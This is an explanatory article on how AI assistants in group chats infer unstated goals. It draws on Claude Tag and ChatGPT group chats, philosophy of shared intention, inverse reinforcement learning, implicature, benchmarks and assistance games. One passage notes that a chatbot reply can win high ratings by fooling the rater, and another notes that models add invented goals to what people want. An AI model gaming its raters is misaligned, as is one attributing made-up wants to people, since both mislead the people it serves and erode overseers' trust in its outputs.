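# How AI assistants in live group conversations infer and act on goals that participants do not state

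## What it means to serve goals that a group has not stated

An AI assistant in a group conversation is a language model that reads what several people write or say and can post into the same conversation. The conversation may be a chat among friends, a company's message channel or a meeting with a live transcript. Participants mostly talk to one another and only occasionally to the assistant. They also leave a lot unsaid, including why they are asking, what everyone already knows and what they would rather keep to themselves. Implicit intent is any goal, preference or constraint that a participant holds, or would endorse if asked, but has not stated.

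An assistant with a single user has one principal (a person on whose behalf it acts), and that person's request usually opens the exchange. A group has several principals, who may want different things, and often none of them makes a request. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assistants that speak up unasked in team discussions, formalizes this setting. The conversation up to turn t is a sequence of messages, H_t = (x_1, …, x_t), where each message x_i is a pair (s_i, c_i) of the speaker and the text. At every turn the assistant chooses an action a_t, which is either silence or a message that the whole group can see. In a busy channel, an assistant chooses silence far more often. A message or action that nobody asked for is called an intervention.

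### Assistants that already do this

The best-known example is ChatGPT's group chats, which OpenAI began piloting in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan on 13 November 2025 and extended to logged-in users worldwide a week later. A user could invite up to twenty people by link to a chat that included ChatGPT. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), the launch notice, says that OpenAI taught the model to follow the conversation and decide from context when to respond and when to stay quiet. Anyone who wanted a reply could write "ChatGPT" in a message. The notice gives no more exact rule for when the model responds, and it reports no error rate.

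Two details of the design are relevant to unstated goals. Each reply counted against the usage limit of the person ChatGPT was answering, and that person's subscription determined which models could write it, so the system treated each reply as an answer to one person, even in a chat of twenty. ChatGPT also did not use personal memories in the group or form new ones from it. If someone had told ChatGPT privately on Monday that she couldn't travel late on Fridays, it would not have had that information in the group on Tuesday. This was good for privacy, but it left the model with little information beyond the conversation and any custom instructions the group had written.

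When group chats launched, Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) noted that most users so far preferred to talk to AI one to one. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody can create or join a group chat from 9 July 2026, and existing chats become read-only at varying times. OpenAI says it wants a simpler product, but it published no usage figures with the notice, so the retirement is weak evidence about how well unprompted replies worked. The company has not dropped the idea of shared conversations. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, from late September 2026, presents ChatGPT as "a shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate".

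The live examples are workplace assistants on the messaging service Slack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes for May 2026 describe agents that can answer relevant follow-up messages in a thread once somebody has mentioned them, unless their creator restricts them to mentions. Anthropic's Claude Tag can respond without being mentioned. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag*, one Claude serves everyone in a channel, and by default it reads messages whether or not anyone has tagged it, according to Anthropic's *When Claude responds*. It usually does nothing, but sometimes it posts a short answer or offers to take a next step, and it can make that offer on a card that only one person sees. It stops reading a channel if the conversation continues long enough without a post from it, or if ten days pass without a mention or a post.

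Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) illustrates what such an assistant might add with an example of two engineers, Priya and Devon, who are chasing the same software bug from opposite ends. Priya posts a theory and Devon posts evidence that bears on it, but neither has time to investigate and neither asks for anything. An earlier version of the product judged each message separately and stayed silent both times, because neither message alone called for a response. The two together did, and the newer version, which reads them together, opens an investigation. Anthropic reports that Claude became roughly 30% better at judging when to respond, but it published no test to support the figure. According to the help page, which is more restrictive than the announcement, Claude starts longer work on an untagged message only where someone in the channel has told it to pick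 up that kind of work.

Priya and Devon are an easy case because both would be glad to have the bug found and neither has anything to hide. Problems arise when someone has left something unsaid on purpose. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* predicted that employees and compliance teams would scrutinize a system that follows workplace conversations and decides for itself when to step in.

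### Three colleagues and a city

Ana, Ben and Chloe, three fictional colleagues in Copenhagen, are choosing between Lisbon and Vienna for a team meeting, in a channel that an assistant reads. All times and prices in the example are illustrative. The meeting runs from Wednesday morning until two o'clock on Friday, and Ben has proposed Lisbon. Ana would get home by seven on Friday night from Vienna, but a little after ten from Lisbon. She must be home by Friday evening and does not want to explain why. She writes, "Lisbon looks lovely, though the flights are long."

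The remark is true and polite, but it gives a weaker reason than her real one. Someone who dislikes flying, worries about the fare, or is making conversation could just as easily say it. Ben takes it for small talk and asks the assistant which hotels in Lisbon have a meeting room.

Ben made his request because he wants a quiet place where three people can work for two and a half days, and a rented studio next to a cheap hotel would do just as well. He didn't state this purpose because spelling it out is tedious. He would tell anyone who asked right away, and asking would do no harm.

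All three take the budget for granted. Their manager set it at 2,400 euros in an email last week, and because they have all read the email, nobody types the number. The assistant never saw the email. This differs from a forgotten constraint, one of the eight kinds of "collaboration breakdown" that Yang and colleagues identify, in which a group overlooks an earlier budget, deadline or decision. Here all three remember the budget, so a reminder would tell them nothing new, but an itinerary for 3,100 euros would show that the assistant had missed something obvious.

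Ana's need to be home on Friday is a hard constraint, but she withholds it for social reasons. She also wants the subject not to come up, so an assistant that reveals her constraint to get her home has not served her. Existing products handle this awkwardly. Claude could offer Ana, on a private card, to look for cities that would get her home by Friday evening, but if she pressed "Yes, do it", a message visible to everyone in the thread would show that she had accepted and quote the suggestion. Claude's notes have the same problem. Anthropic has Claude keep them by channel and lets anyone in the channel read and change them. This openness is useful for a bug report, but it would also expose a note about Ana's Fridays to Ben and Chloe.

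Chloe hasn't thought about what the meeting is for, so she has not yet formed a goal for it. If someone asked her on Monday whether she would rather have long working days or time for the three of them to get to know each other, she would have no answer. By Wednesday, after some talk, she might have a firm one. The definition of implicit intent can be stretched to cover her, since she would endorse one of the two options if somebody suggested it. But an assistant that suggests it helps form the goal it then serves.

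### One person's goal, everyone's goal, the group's goal

Only Ana has the goal of being home on Friday, while each of the three separately has the goal of a cheap flight. Holding a meeting together seems to be a different kind of goal, one that philosophers have spent decades trying to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* starts from a case by John Searle in which people scattered about a park each run to the same shelter when it begins to rain. If the same people made the same movements as dancers in a performance, an observer would see no difference, but only the dancers would be doing something together. An assistant that reads text is in the observer's position, because three people who each happen to want to go to Vienna may type much the same words as three people who have undertaken to go somewhere together.

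Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, explains shared intention in terms of ordinary individual intentions. He imagines two people who share an intention to travel to Boston and gives five conditions for sharing such an intention.

- Each intends that the two of them travel together.
- Each intends that this come about partly through the other's own intention, which rules out throwing the other into the car trunk.
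- Each intends that their sub-plans mesh and that they respond to one another along the way.
- Each one's intention lasts, other things equal, if and only if the other's does.
- All of this is largely out in the open between them.

Bratman claims that the five conditions are sufficient for acting together, but not that they are necessary, and he sets larger groups aside. The third condition is still useful here. If Ben and Chloe intend a trip whose parts fit together, a return flight that Ana cannot take is a fault in their plan as well as hers, although they can't see it. An assistant that mentions Vienna is therefore not necessarily taking Ana's side against them. Bratman also allows members to take part for different reasons, so the plan can make room for Ana's Friday without anyone learning what it is for.

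Grosz and Kraus (1996) reached a related view in computer science while revising SharedPlans, a model of collaborative planning meant partly for systems that take part in dialogue. The older version broke every joint action directly into actions by single agents. That doesn't work for planning a team meeting, where choosing the city is a joint task within the larger one and each person's private travel plan must fit the common plan. An assistant that stored only three lists of individual wishes could not represent the decision the group is making together.

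The philosopher Margaret Gilbert's notion of "joint commitment" is stronger. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such a commitment arises only when everyone has expressed readiness for it, and it ends only when everyone agrees to end it. While it lasts, each person owes it to the others to do their part. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes too fast for her to keep up, Sue is entitled to rebuke him. Bratman accepts that such obligations often accompany shared intentions but denies that they are essential. In his counterexample, a pillager and a lazy plunderer raid a village together, but the plunderer can hardly have a duty to do more of the looting. Gilbert replies that the duty is real but of a special, non-moral kind. Many philosophers think it is too strong to say that no one may leave without the others' agreement.

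The disagreement between Gilbert and Bratman matters when interpreting a "sure" in a chat. *Shared Intentionality*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, uses the exchange "Want to X?", "Sure" to show how a joint commitment begins. Suppose Ben writes "Lisbon then?" and Ana, under pressure, writes "sure". On Gilbert's account, she now needs the others' consent to back out. On Bratman's, she may still change her mind, though she will have raised expectations that she ought to take seriously. Either way, it would have been easier for her to bring up Vienna before saying "sure" than after.

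A group can also arrive at a position that none of its members holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three colleagues, A, B and C, deciding whether to take the train from the airport in Chicago. They agree to take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. A thinks it is too slow, B thinks it is unsafe, and C thinks the view is too poor. Each accepts the other two points, so a majority of two to one thinks the train meets each condition, although nobody thinks it meets all three.

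The members vote unanimously against boarding the train if they vote on the conclusion, but they board if they vote on each premise and then draw the conclusion. Philip Pettit takes groups that follow the second procedure as evidence that a group can have a mind of its own. His critics answer that the members' own wish to keep the group consistent is enough to explain what it does. An assistant doesn't have to settle that dispute, but it cannot help such a group without knowing which procedure the group follows, and people in a chat seldom say.

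### Common ground

In a 1991 chapter on grounding in communication, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people in conversation keep track of their common ground, which is what they know, assume or have agreed, and know that the others share. Common ground grows when one person presents something and another gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, a "right", or a reply that makes sense only if the message got through. They move on once they believe that the understanding is good enough for their purpose. In a room, much of this evidence comes from faces and voices. People in a text chat lose those cues but can scroll back through earlier messages.

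An assistant that has read every message may still not share the group's common ground. The transcript doesn't mention the 2,400-euro budget because everybody knows it, and it doesn't mention Ana's Friday because only Ana knows about it. The assistant might guess about Ana's Friday, but the transcript doesn't show which of the two is common knowledge. An assistant that misses the budget wastes the group's time with plans they can't afford. One that treats a guess about Ana as common knowledge reveals that guess to everyone, which nobody can undo.

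The assistant's wording therefore matters a good deal. Saying "Since Ana needs to be back on Friday evening, Vienna may suit better" makes her constraint common ground, so all three participants know it and know that the others do. The assistant could instead say "Vienna would get everyone home about three hours earlier on Friday", which adds only a fact about flights that Ana can use or ignore. Ben and Chloe don't know why the assistant chose that fact, and whether this is entirely fair to them depends on what the assistant owes to participants who want different things.

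### What would count as success

One way to judge whether an assistant has served an unstated goal is by what the person would have said if asked. This standard leaves authority with the person, and one can test it by asking. Claude's private card comes close to this standard because it names an offer and lets the person answer yes or no. But people's answers depend on who is listening. If Ana is asked in the channel whether she needs to be back by a certain time, she says that any city is fine, though she may say seven o'clock if she is asked alone. Chloe, on Monday, has no answer in either setting.

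Judging the assistant by what the person endorses afterwards works better in Chloe's case, because the judgment comes after she has formed a view. It also takes the outcome into account. But people can only endorse what they have noticed, and if Ana gets home by seven because of a remark about flight times, she may never connect the two. People also find reasons for choices they have already lived with, and an assistant can influence the wants by which they later judge it. Anthropic approximates this standard by having Claude record whether people in a channel act on its unprompted replies or ignore them, and reply less where they ignore it. This measure is rough because people can act on a reply without being glad of it.

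The remaining standard is what is good for the person, whatever she says before or after the assistant acts. Something like it seems unavoidable, because people misjudge their own interests, and most of us want a friend who would tell us so. But someone has to judge what is good for her, and a language model can't judge that well from a transcript and a stray remark about flights.

The three standards can each favour a different plan. Suppose that Ana has looked after her father every weekend for months, starting on Friday evening, and that her brother would gladly take a turn if she asked. When asked in front of the others, she says that any city is fine, so the first standard favours Lisbon, Ben's choice, with the late flight home. Afterwards, though, she would endorse Vienna, which gets her home by seven without any questions. Her doctor or her brother might think it would do her good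 to stay in Lisbon for the weekend and spend two days by the sea while someone else looks after her father. But she would feel guilty for part of the weekend and later say that she should have gone home.

When Ana is asked in private, the first two standards give the same answer about Vienna, so at least in this case they differed because the others were listening. The third standard's answer doesn't change. When someone has deliberately kept a preference from the group, the answer they would give in private seems the best guide of the three, because using it respects their silence toward the others and doesn't require the assistant to know their life better than they do.

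Current evaluations use none of the three. Yang and colleagues have a language model judge whether the assistant's action fits the state of the collaboration, whether it interrupts and whether it is concise. Anthropic grades Claude's choices against a rubric that includes how useful a comment is, how confident Claude is in it and whether a person is better placed to respond. Both approaches measure what a sensible outsider would think of the message. An outsider who reads "Lisbon looks lovely, though the flights are long" would probably see no breakdown to repair and would mark silence as correct, even though it leaves Ana on the late flight.

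## How much of a person's goal can be read from the text

To help Ana, the assistant has to work backwards from a sentence about flights to what she is trying to achieve. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function that scores every action in every situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Much of this work concerns physical actions such as driving, but its limits also apply to chat, because people write messages for a purpose too.

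### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal, and there are usually many. They always include the function that assigns zero to everything, because a person who is indifferent to every outcome can't do better by acting differently. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that this ambiguity remains even when the observer knows perfectly how the person would behave. Researchers say that the reward is not identifiable, meaning that the evidence could not single it out even in principle.

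Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Ana would rank the options in the same order if all her rewards were doubled or all increased by ten. Watching a person in different circumstances can remove some of the remaining ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that, for a class of models in which choices are partly random, the observer needs to see the person act on the same reward function in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors (rates at which the person values later rewards less than earlier ones).

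Different flight times would distinguish Ana's goal from a dislike of long flights. Suppose the Lisbon flight landed at five on Friday and the Vienna flight at eleven. Someone who dislikes long flights would still choose Vienna, but Ana would choose Lisbon. However, the group chooses its city only once, so the assistant sees one decision under one set of flight times.

All this assumes that people choose well, given what they want. They often don't, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that inferring what they want then becomes much harder. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour π, and any pair for which p(R) = π explains it. Their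 first theorem is that for every behaviour and every reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. This is true because one can always choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

No amount of observation can rule out that Ana longs to spend Friday night in Lisbon and systematically argues against what she wants. Nobody would believe this about her, but it is about as simple as a sensible account of her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and turning the sensible account into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. An account in which Ana wants nothing and just behaves as she does is among the simplest of all. A realistic account is probably longer because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is, though Armstrong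 and Mindermann give only an informal argument for this.

Acting on the wrong goal can lead to a large loss. This loss, called regret, is the gap between the value a course of action yields and the most that any could have yielded. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does, its regret would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

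People nevertheless judge one another's motives every day, and often agree, because they share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Such assumptions can't come from observed behaviour alone, and they vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A language model presumably absorbs many of these assumptions from text in which people explain each other's behaviour. It can therefore make sensible guesses about Ana, but it bases them on how people in general talk.

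When Ana writes "Lisbon looks lovely, though the flights are long," she may be tactfully avoiding saying that she must be home on Friday evening, or she may dislike long flights and be saying so. Suppose, for illustration, that a tactful person who had to be home on Friday would write this sentence 20% of the time, and a blunt person never would, because she would just say that she has to be back. Suppose also that someone who dislikes long flights would write it 10% of the time, tactful or not.

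The assistant's reading of the sentence depends on how likely it thinks Ana is to be tactful. If it puts the chance at 50%, the sentence has a probability of 10% under either explanation, so reading it gives no reason to prefer one. If it puts the chance at 90%, the probability is 18% under the Friday explanation and 10% under the dislike of flying, so the sentence favours Friday. If it puts the chance at only 10%, the probabilities are 2% and 10%, and the sentence favours the dislike of flying by five to one.

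An assistant could get that assumption from her history. If she once called a restaurant "a little far" and later told Ben that it had nothing she could eat, the tactful reading becomes much more likely. An assistant that joined the channel last week has no such history.

### Meaning more than one says

Ana's colleagues can still infer something from her sentence, because people routinely mean more than they say. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. On his account, a listener assumes that the speaker is cooperating, which involves being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the moment requires. The listener then looks for a meaning that fits this assumption. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) give the example of someone who answers an invitation with "I have a lot of work to do". The reply doesn't literally accept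 or decline the invitation, so the listener concludes that it is a refusal.

The same reasoning works on "though the flights are long". Ben and Chloe know roughly where Lisbon is, so they hardly need to be told how long the flights are. The remark is relevant mainly if it counts against Lisbon, so Ana probably has a reservation. The reasoning doesn't show how strong the reservation is or why she has it. An implicature also includes only what the speaker means the listener to work out. Ana may want Ben to notice that she is lukewarm about Lisbon, but she doesn't want him to work out that she has to be home on Friday. Even a listener who recovered everything she meant to convey would not know about Friday.

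Grice's account also covers the missing budget, since a cooperative speaker doesn't tell people what they already know.

Even intended meanings are hard to identify. Hota and Jokinen describe implicature as systematic but not automatic, because the same words can carry several intended meanings and listeners don't draw the same inference in every context. They sort indirect remarks to chatbots into requests for information, requests for guidance and expressions of feeling. "I don't know how to start this assignment" is phrased as a statement but works as a request for guidance. Ana's sentence might also be a request for guidance, in which case the assistant should mention somewhere nearer. It might equally be a mild complaint about a trip she is happy to take, in which case the assistant doesn't need to do anything.

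In Hota and Jokinen's experiments, larger models interpreted such remarks more like people did. People also rated a model's replies as better and more relevant when its instructions stated the implied intent. In those remarks, a user addresses a chatbot, presumably hoping that it will understand, whereas Ana addressed hers to Ben and Chloe.

Silence offers even less to interpret. Suppose Ben writes "Lisbon then?" and Chloe doesn't reply. She may agree and see no need to say so, she may be on a call and not have seen the message, or she may dislike the idea and not want to be the one who objects. If she posts about something else an hour later, she has probably seen the question, but the assistant still can't tell from her silence whether she agrees or dislikes the idea.

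Some groups handle this with a rule, such as treating a proposal as agreed unless someone objects by noon. Chloe's silence then counts as consent, whether or not she likes the plan. Without such a rule, an assistant that sums up the thread as "everyone is fine with Lisbon" is reporting an agreement that the messages don't establish, since Ben made a proposal, Ana was lukewarm and Chloe didn't reply.

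### What a group knows and its chat leaves out

The thread seldom shows whether a group has such a rule or whether anyone follows it. In *How Much Can AI Understand?*, Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2026) identify six types of information that a reader needs to understand a discussion in a group with a shared history. They drew on two studies of experienced Wikipedia editors, who decide through long written discussions what articles should contain. In one study they examined how editors read discussions without help, and in the other they observed editors using a prototype with features based on a language model. The examples in the right-hand column are invented for the three colleagues.

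| Type of information | Where it lies | Example from the choice of a city |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | In the discussion | "The flights are long" |
| Community norm | In the discussion | "We said we'd decide by Thursday" |
| People | In the discussion | Ana, Ben and Chloe wrote the messages |
| Norm context | Outside the discussion, in the wider community | The team has missed every such deadline so far |
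| People context | Outside the discussion, in the wider community | Ben organized the last three meetings, and the others usually go along with him |
| Discussion topic | Outside the community | Flight times and hotel prices |

An assistant can look up flight times, but context about norms and people is harder to obtain. Cho and colleagues suggest that understanding a norm may require its official wording, each member's own understanding of it, and the understanding members have reached together in practice. Context about people includes their experience, background, role, relationships and character. In one of their examples, a project team knows that a certain argument comes from an important stakeholder it usually defers to. A newcomer who reads a summary of the arguments would miss this and would need a senior colleague to explain it quietly. Similarly, a "sure" from Ana is weaker evidence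 of what she wants if she always goes along with Ben than if she often overrules him.

Such context is comparatively easy to find on Wikipedia. Registered editors leave edit histories and describe themselves on user pages, and the community has written essays on some of its unofficial conventions. It is harder to find for three colleagues in Copenhagen, who keep no record of who defers to whom.

Cho and colleagues warn that a system that lacks this knowledge can create a false consensus. If it passes on only the points it judges important, it can erase minority opinions. The group may then act on a decision that has less support than it seems to have, and the disagreement may return later as a conflict. Cho and colleagues also expect contributions that the system can interpret easily to count for more, which would put Ana's hint at a disadvantage to Ben's plain proposal. They support this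 warning with argument and don't measure how often such errors occur.

They propose that the system find, rank and connect information, with links back to the original messages, and leave the final interpretation to people. This suits someone who reads a summary and can check it. It is less useful to an assistant deciding whether to mention Vienna, because that decision requires some interpretation of what Ana meant.

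### How well models find what a user left out

Two studies from 2026 measured how well language models recover requirements that a user didn't state. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. In one scenario, a user asks an AI agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. Connecting the AirPods fulfils the literal request, but for both people to hear the podcast properly, the agent also has to switch on mono audio, centre the skewed left-right balance, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the audio setting changes.

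In the other scenarios too, the request looks simple, but the right response depends on something the agent can discover by exploring. For example, a user who asks the agent to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor expects it to remove internal comments about pricing first. The agent can take up to fifty steps but cannot ask the user anything. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone according to written rules, and GPT-5.2 checks the result against a list of criteria.

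The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of the scenarios, give or take about seven points. GPT-5 did so in 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 39.5%, Gemini 3 Pro in 38.5%, and the weakest model, Gemma 3n E4B, in 4.9%. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria on average, including nearly half of them in the scenarios it failed. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.1 scored only 20.5%. Extended thinking added about 1.5 points for two models and nothing for the others.

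The 48.3% figure applies to hard cases and to models available in early 2026. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised draft scenarios to make models fail, and kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed it completely. These models would probably get a higher share of everyday requests right. Two other experts checked each scenario, but the scenarios still reflect Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's own view of what users expect, and they acknowledge that people of other cultures, ages or technical backgrounds may expect different things.

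Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful attempts and found that agents often acted without first checking the calendar, the connected devices or the accessibility settings. The information they needed was available in all these cases, so the benchmark largely measures whether an agent checks for it. If Ana hasn't put her Friday evening commitments in her calendar or mentioned them in the chat, checking won't reveal them.

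Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave models much more direct evidence of what a person wanted. In their motivating example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees. The customer's goal included conditions that she never stated because she misunderstood what the chatbot would do.

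To turn this into a test, Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 formal planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains. Each problem's goal had two to six conditions, such as "block 5 is on block 1", and they withheld one to five of these from the model. They also gave the simulated person false beliefs about the starting situation. They then gave the model the remaining goal conditions, a description of the possible actions, the person's beliefs and the plan she expected the machine to carry out, and asked it to name all of her goal conditions.

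In a further round, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions first. Another language model, which knew the true goals, answered for the person. The table shows the share of hidden conditions that two of the models recovered before and after the questions, using the same basic prompt.

| Domain | Gemma-4-26B, before | Gemma-4-26B, after | Qwen3.5-27B, before | Qwen3.5-27B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
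| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 33% | 66% | 44% | 47% |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 49% | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Driverlog (delivering packages) | 37% | 52% | 66% | 57% |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 48% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Satellite (taking images) | 30% | 37% | 55% | 51% |

Getting the whole hidden set right, with nothing extra, was harder. Before any questions, Qwen did so in 56% of the Rovers problems and Gemma in only 8% of the Satellite ones. The models generated questions only when instructed to. Asking questions improved Gemma's results in every domain but Qwen's in only one. It also raised the share of answers that included goals the person didn't have, from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. An invented goal makes the answer to a planning problem wrong, and in a group chat it could lead the assistant to tell Ben and Chloe that Ana is afraid of flying when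 she isn't.

Sikes and Sreedharan tested fairly small open models, and some runs never finished. The model that played the person sometimes revealed the goals and sometimes made false statements, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a leading model could do with a real person's answers. But few assistants in a chat will ever see a complete plan, a list of all possible actions and an accurate account of what the person believes, and Ana's assistant has only one remark about flights.

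### Groups, real and simulated

Both studies involve one user at a time, so they don't test whether a model can attribute a detected constraint to the right member of a group, or recognize that one participant is hiding something from the others. They also don't cover hidden goals that conflict. A group may make some inferences easier. If Ben has known Ana for years and answers her remark with "we could look at somewhere closer", his reply is evidence of what she meant. Neither study shows how far such help offsets the added difficulty of a group.

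Language models could play all the participants, which would make group tests cheap. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) checked how closely such simulations resemble real conversations. They took 300 excerpts from debates and from real business, academic and government meetings. They gave models thirty turns of each conversation, with a summary of the earlier discussion, and had them write the next thirty turns for everyone. They then used another model, o4-mini, to look for ten kinds of awkward behaviour in the real and simulated continuations, including misunderstandings, interruptions and evasive answers.

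In the real continuations, o4-mini counted an average of 1.35 turns with unclear intent, such as a bare "Maybe" from someone asked whether they agree, and 1.24 evasive answers. It found neither in any of the 300 conversations that GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time. The simulated speakers repeated themselves more than the real ones and gave almost four times as much redundant information.

Kamoi and colleagues could not fix this with instructions. When they told GPT-4.1 to include such behaviours about as often as they occurred in the preceding conversation, it greatly overdid them. Its simulations fell from 8.6 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale of collaborativeness, on which the real conversations scored 5.7. Fine-tuning on 1,450 real excerpts brought the score to 5.7, but the fine-tuned model still repeated itself about five times as often as people did and produced fewer than half as many turns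 with unclear intent.

The counts are rough. In a sample that five human annotators also read, o4-mini flagged 42 turns as unclear in intent, while the annotators flagged about ten on average. The real rate is therefore probably well below 1.35. But the contrast is more convincing because o4-mini found no unclear turns in the simulations, even though it tends to over-report them. Kamoi and colleagues got mostly similar results with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4. All the conversations were in English, and meetings and debates may differ from casual chat.

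These differences are a problem for any test of implicit intent that uses simulated participants, because people often leave their goals unstated in vague and evasive turns. A simulated Ana whose script says she must be home on Friday may well drop clearer hints than the real one. An assistant that serves the simulated Ana well could still miss what the real Ana wants, and one that learns from many such conversations may learn to take people at their word. The same doubt applies to the simulated person in Sikes and Sreedharan's study. In a smaller comparison based on 25 real conversations with chatbots, Kamoi and colleagues found that real users were sometimes unclear about their intent, while simulated users never were.

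Replaying real people's messages avoids some of the problems with simulating them. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes simulated players who could consult an assistant during a board game. The researchers gave the simulated players 14 human messages to imitate, but the players still wrote differently from people, for instance by naming exact board positions more often. The researchers therefore used real players' messages to test how a player's message affects the assistant's reply. In a group chat, a replay works only up to the assistant's first message. If the assistant mentions Vienna, the old transcript doesn't show what Ana, Ben and Chloe would have written next.

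## Inferring one participant's goal from words and actions

People make sense of one another by assuming that others act more or less sensibly, given what they want. A program can use the same assumption by estimating, for each goal Ana might have, how likely she would be to write what she wrote. Researchers call this inverse planning because it runs a planner backwards, from behaviour to goal. Many goals can still fit the same behaviour, but the program gives each one a probability, which shows the uncertainty that a single guess would hide. The standard framework for acting on these probabilities is the assistance game.

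### A shared goal that only one player knows

An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, who share one goal that only the person knows. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as follows. At each step t the world is in a state s_t. The person takes an action a^H_t, the assistant takes an action a^R_t, and both receive the same reward, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ). The symbol θ stands for what the person wants, and it doesn't change during the game. The person knows θ when she acts. The assistant knows only how probable each θ was at the start and what has happened since. Both try to maximize the expected total reward,

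J = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ) ],

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

Most chatbots are trained partly on human ratings of their replies. Laidlaw and colleagues object that a reply can get a high rating by fooling the rater, and that rating replies one at a time discourages asking questions, because their benefit comes later. In an assistance game the reward depends on θ itself, so a plan gets no extra reward for merely looking good to Ana.

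Uncertainty about θ gives the assistant a reason to watch and ask. Suppose that a plan that suits Ana is worth 10 points, any other plan is worth nothing, and the assistant thinks two plans are equally likely to suit her. If it acts at once, it scores 5 points on average. If it first waits briefly or asks a question, and this settles the matter but deducts 1 point, it scores 9. An assistant that was already 95% sure of one plan would expect 9.5 points from acting at once, so it would have no reason to wait. Designers therefore don't have to program curiosity as a separate aim. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), one of the papers that introduced such games, points out that because the person and the assistant share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn.

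An assistant should interpret a person's actions differently when the person is teaching it. Classical inverse reinforcement learning treats a demonstration as what the person would have done unobserved. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that in the best pair of strategies for an assistance game, the person chooses actions partly for what they convey, and the assistant interprets them accordingly.

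This fits Ana badly. She might be glad for the assistant to know about her Friday, but Ben and Chloe would also learn anything she told it in the channel, so her sentence is vaguer than a willing teacher's would be. An assistant that took the sentence as her best effort to explain herself would conclude that she has only a mild complaint about flights.

### CLIPS, step by step

Computing the best pair of strategies exactly is intractable in general. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) simplify the problem by fixing a model of how the person behaves and having the assistant respond to that model. They call their program CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search).

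One test setting for CLIPS is a puzzle on a grid with locked doors, coloured keys and four coloured gems. The person wants one of the gems. A robot can fetch keys and open doors for her, but it can't pick up gems. Each key opens one door of its own colour. In one puzzle, the person takes a few steps and asks for the red key. The grid contains three red keys, and CLIPS works out which one to bring.

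It starts with a prior over goals. Before the person does anything, each gem has a probability of one quarter.

CLIPS next computes a joint plan for each gem, made up of what the person and the robot would each do to reach it efficiently. It assumes that the person has such a plan in mind and expects the robot to do its share, so it doesn't need to reason about what she thinks the robot thinks she wants.

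People don't follow even their own plans perfectly, so CLIPS treats the person as approximately rational. The probability that the two players take actions a^h and a^r in state s is

π(a^h, a^r | s) = exp(−β · Q(s, a^h, a^r)) / Σ exp(−β · Q(s, ã^h, ã^r)),

where the sum runs over all the pairs of actions available. Researchers call this a Boltzmann policy. Q is the estimated cost of reaching the goal if the players take these actions now, and β measures how reliably the person picks the cheaper option. Suppose there are only two options, costing 4 and 6. With β = 1, the person picks the cheaper one 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, she picks it only 55% of the time, so her choice tells an observer very little. A step away from the yellow gem counts against yellow without ruling it out. CLIPS doesn't know β in advance, so it considers 33 values between 1/8 and 32 and shifts weight towards those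 that fit the person's behaviour.

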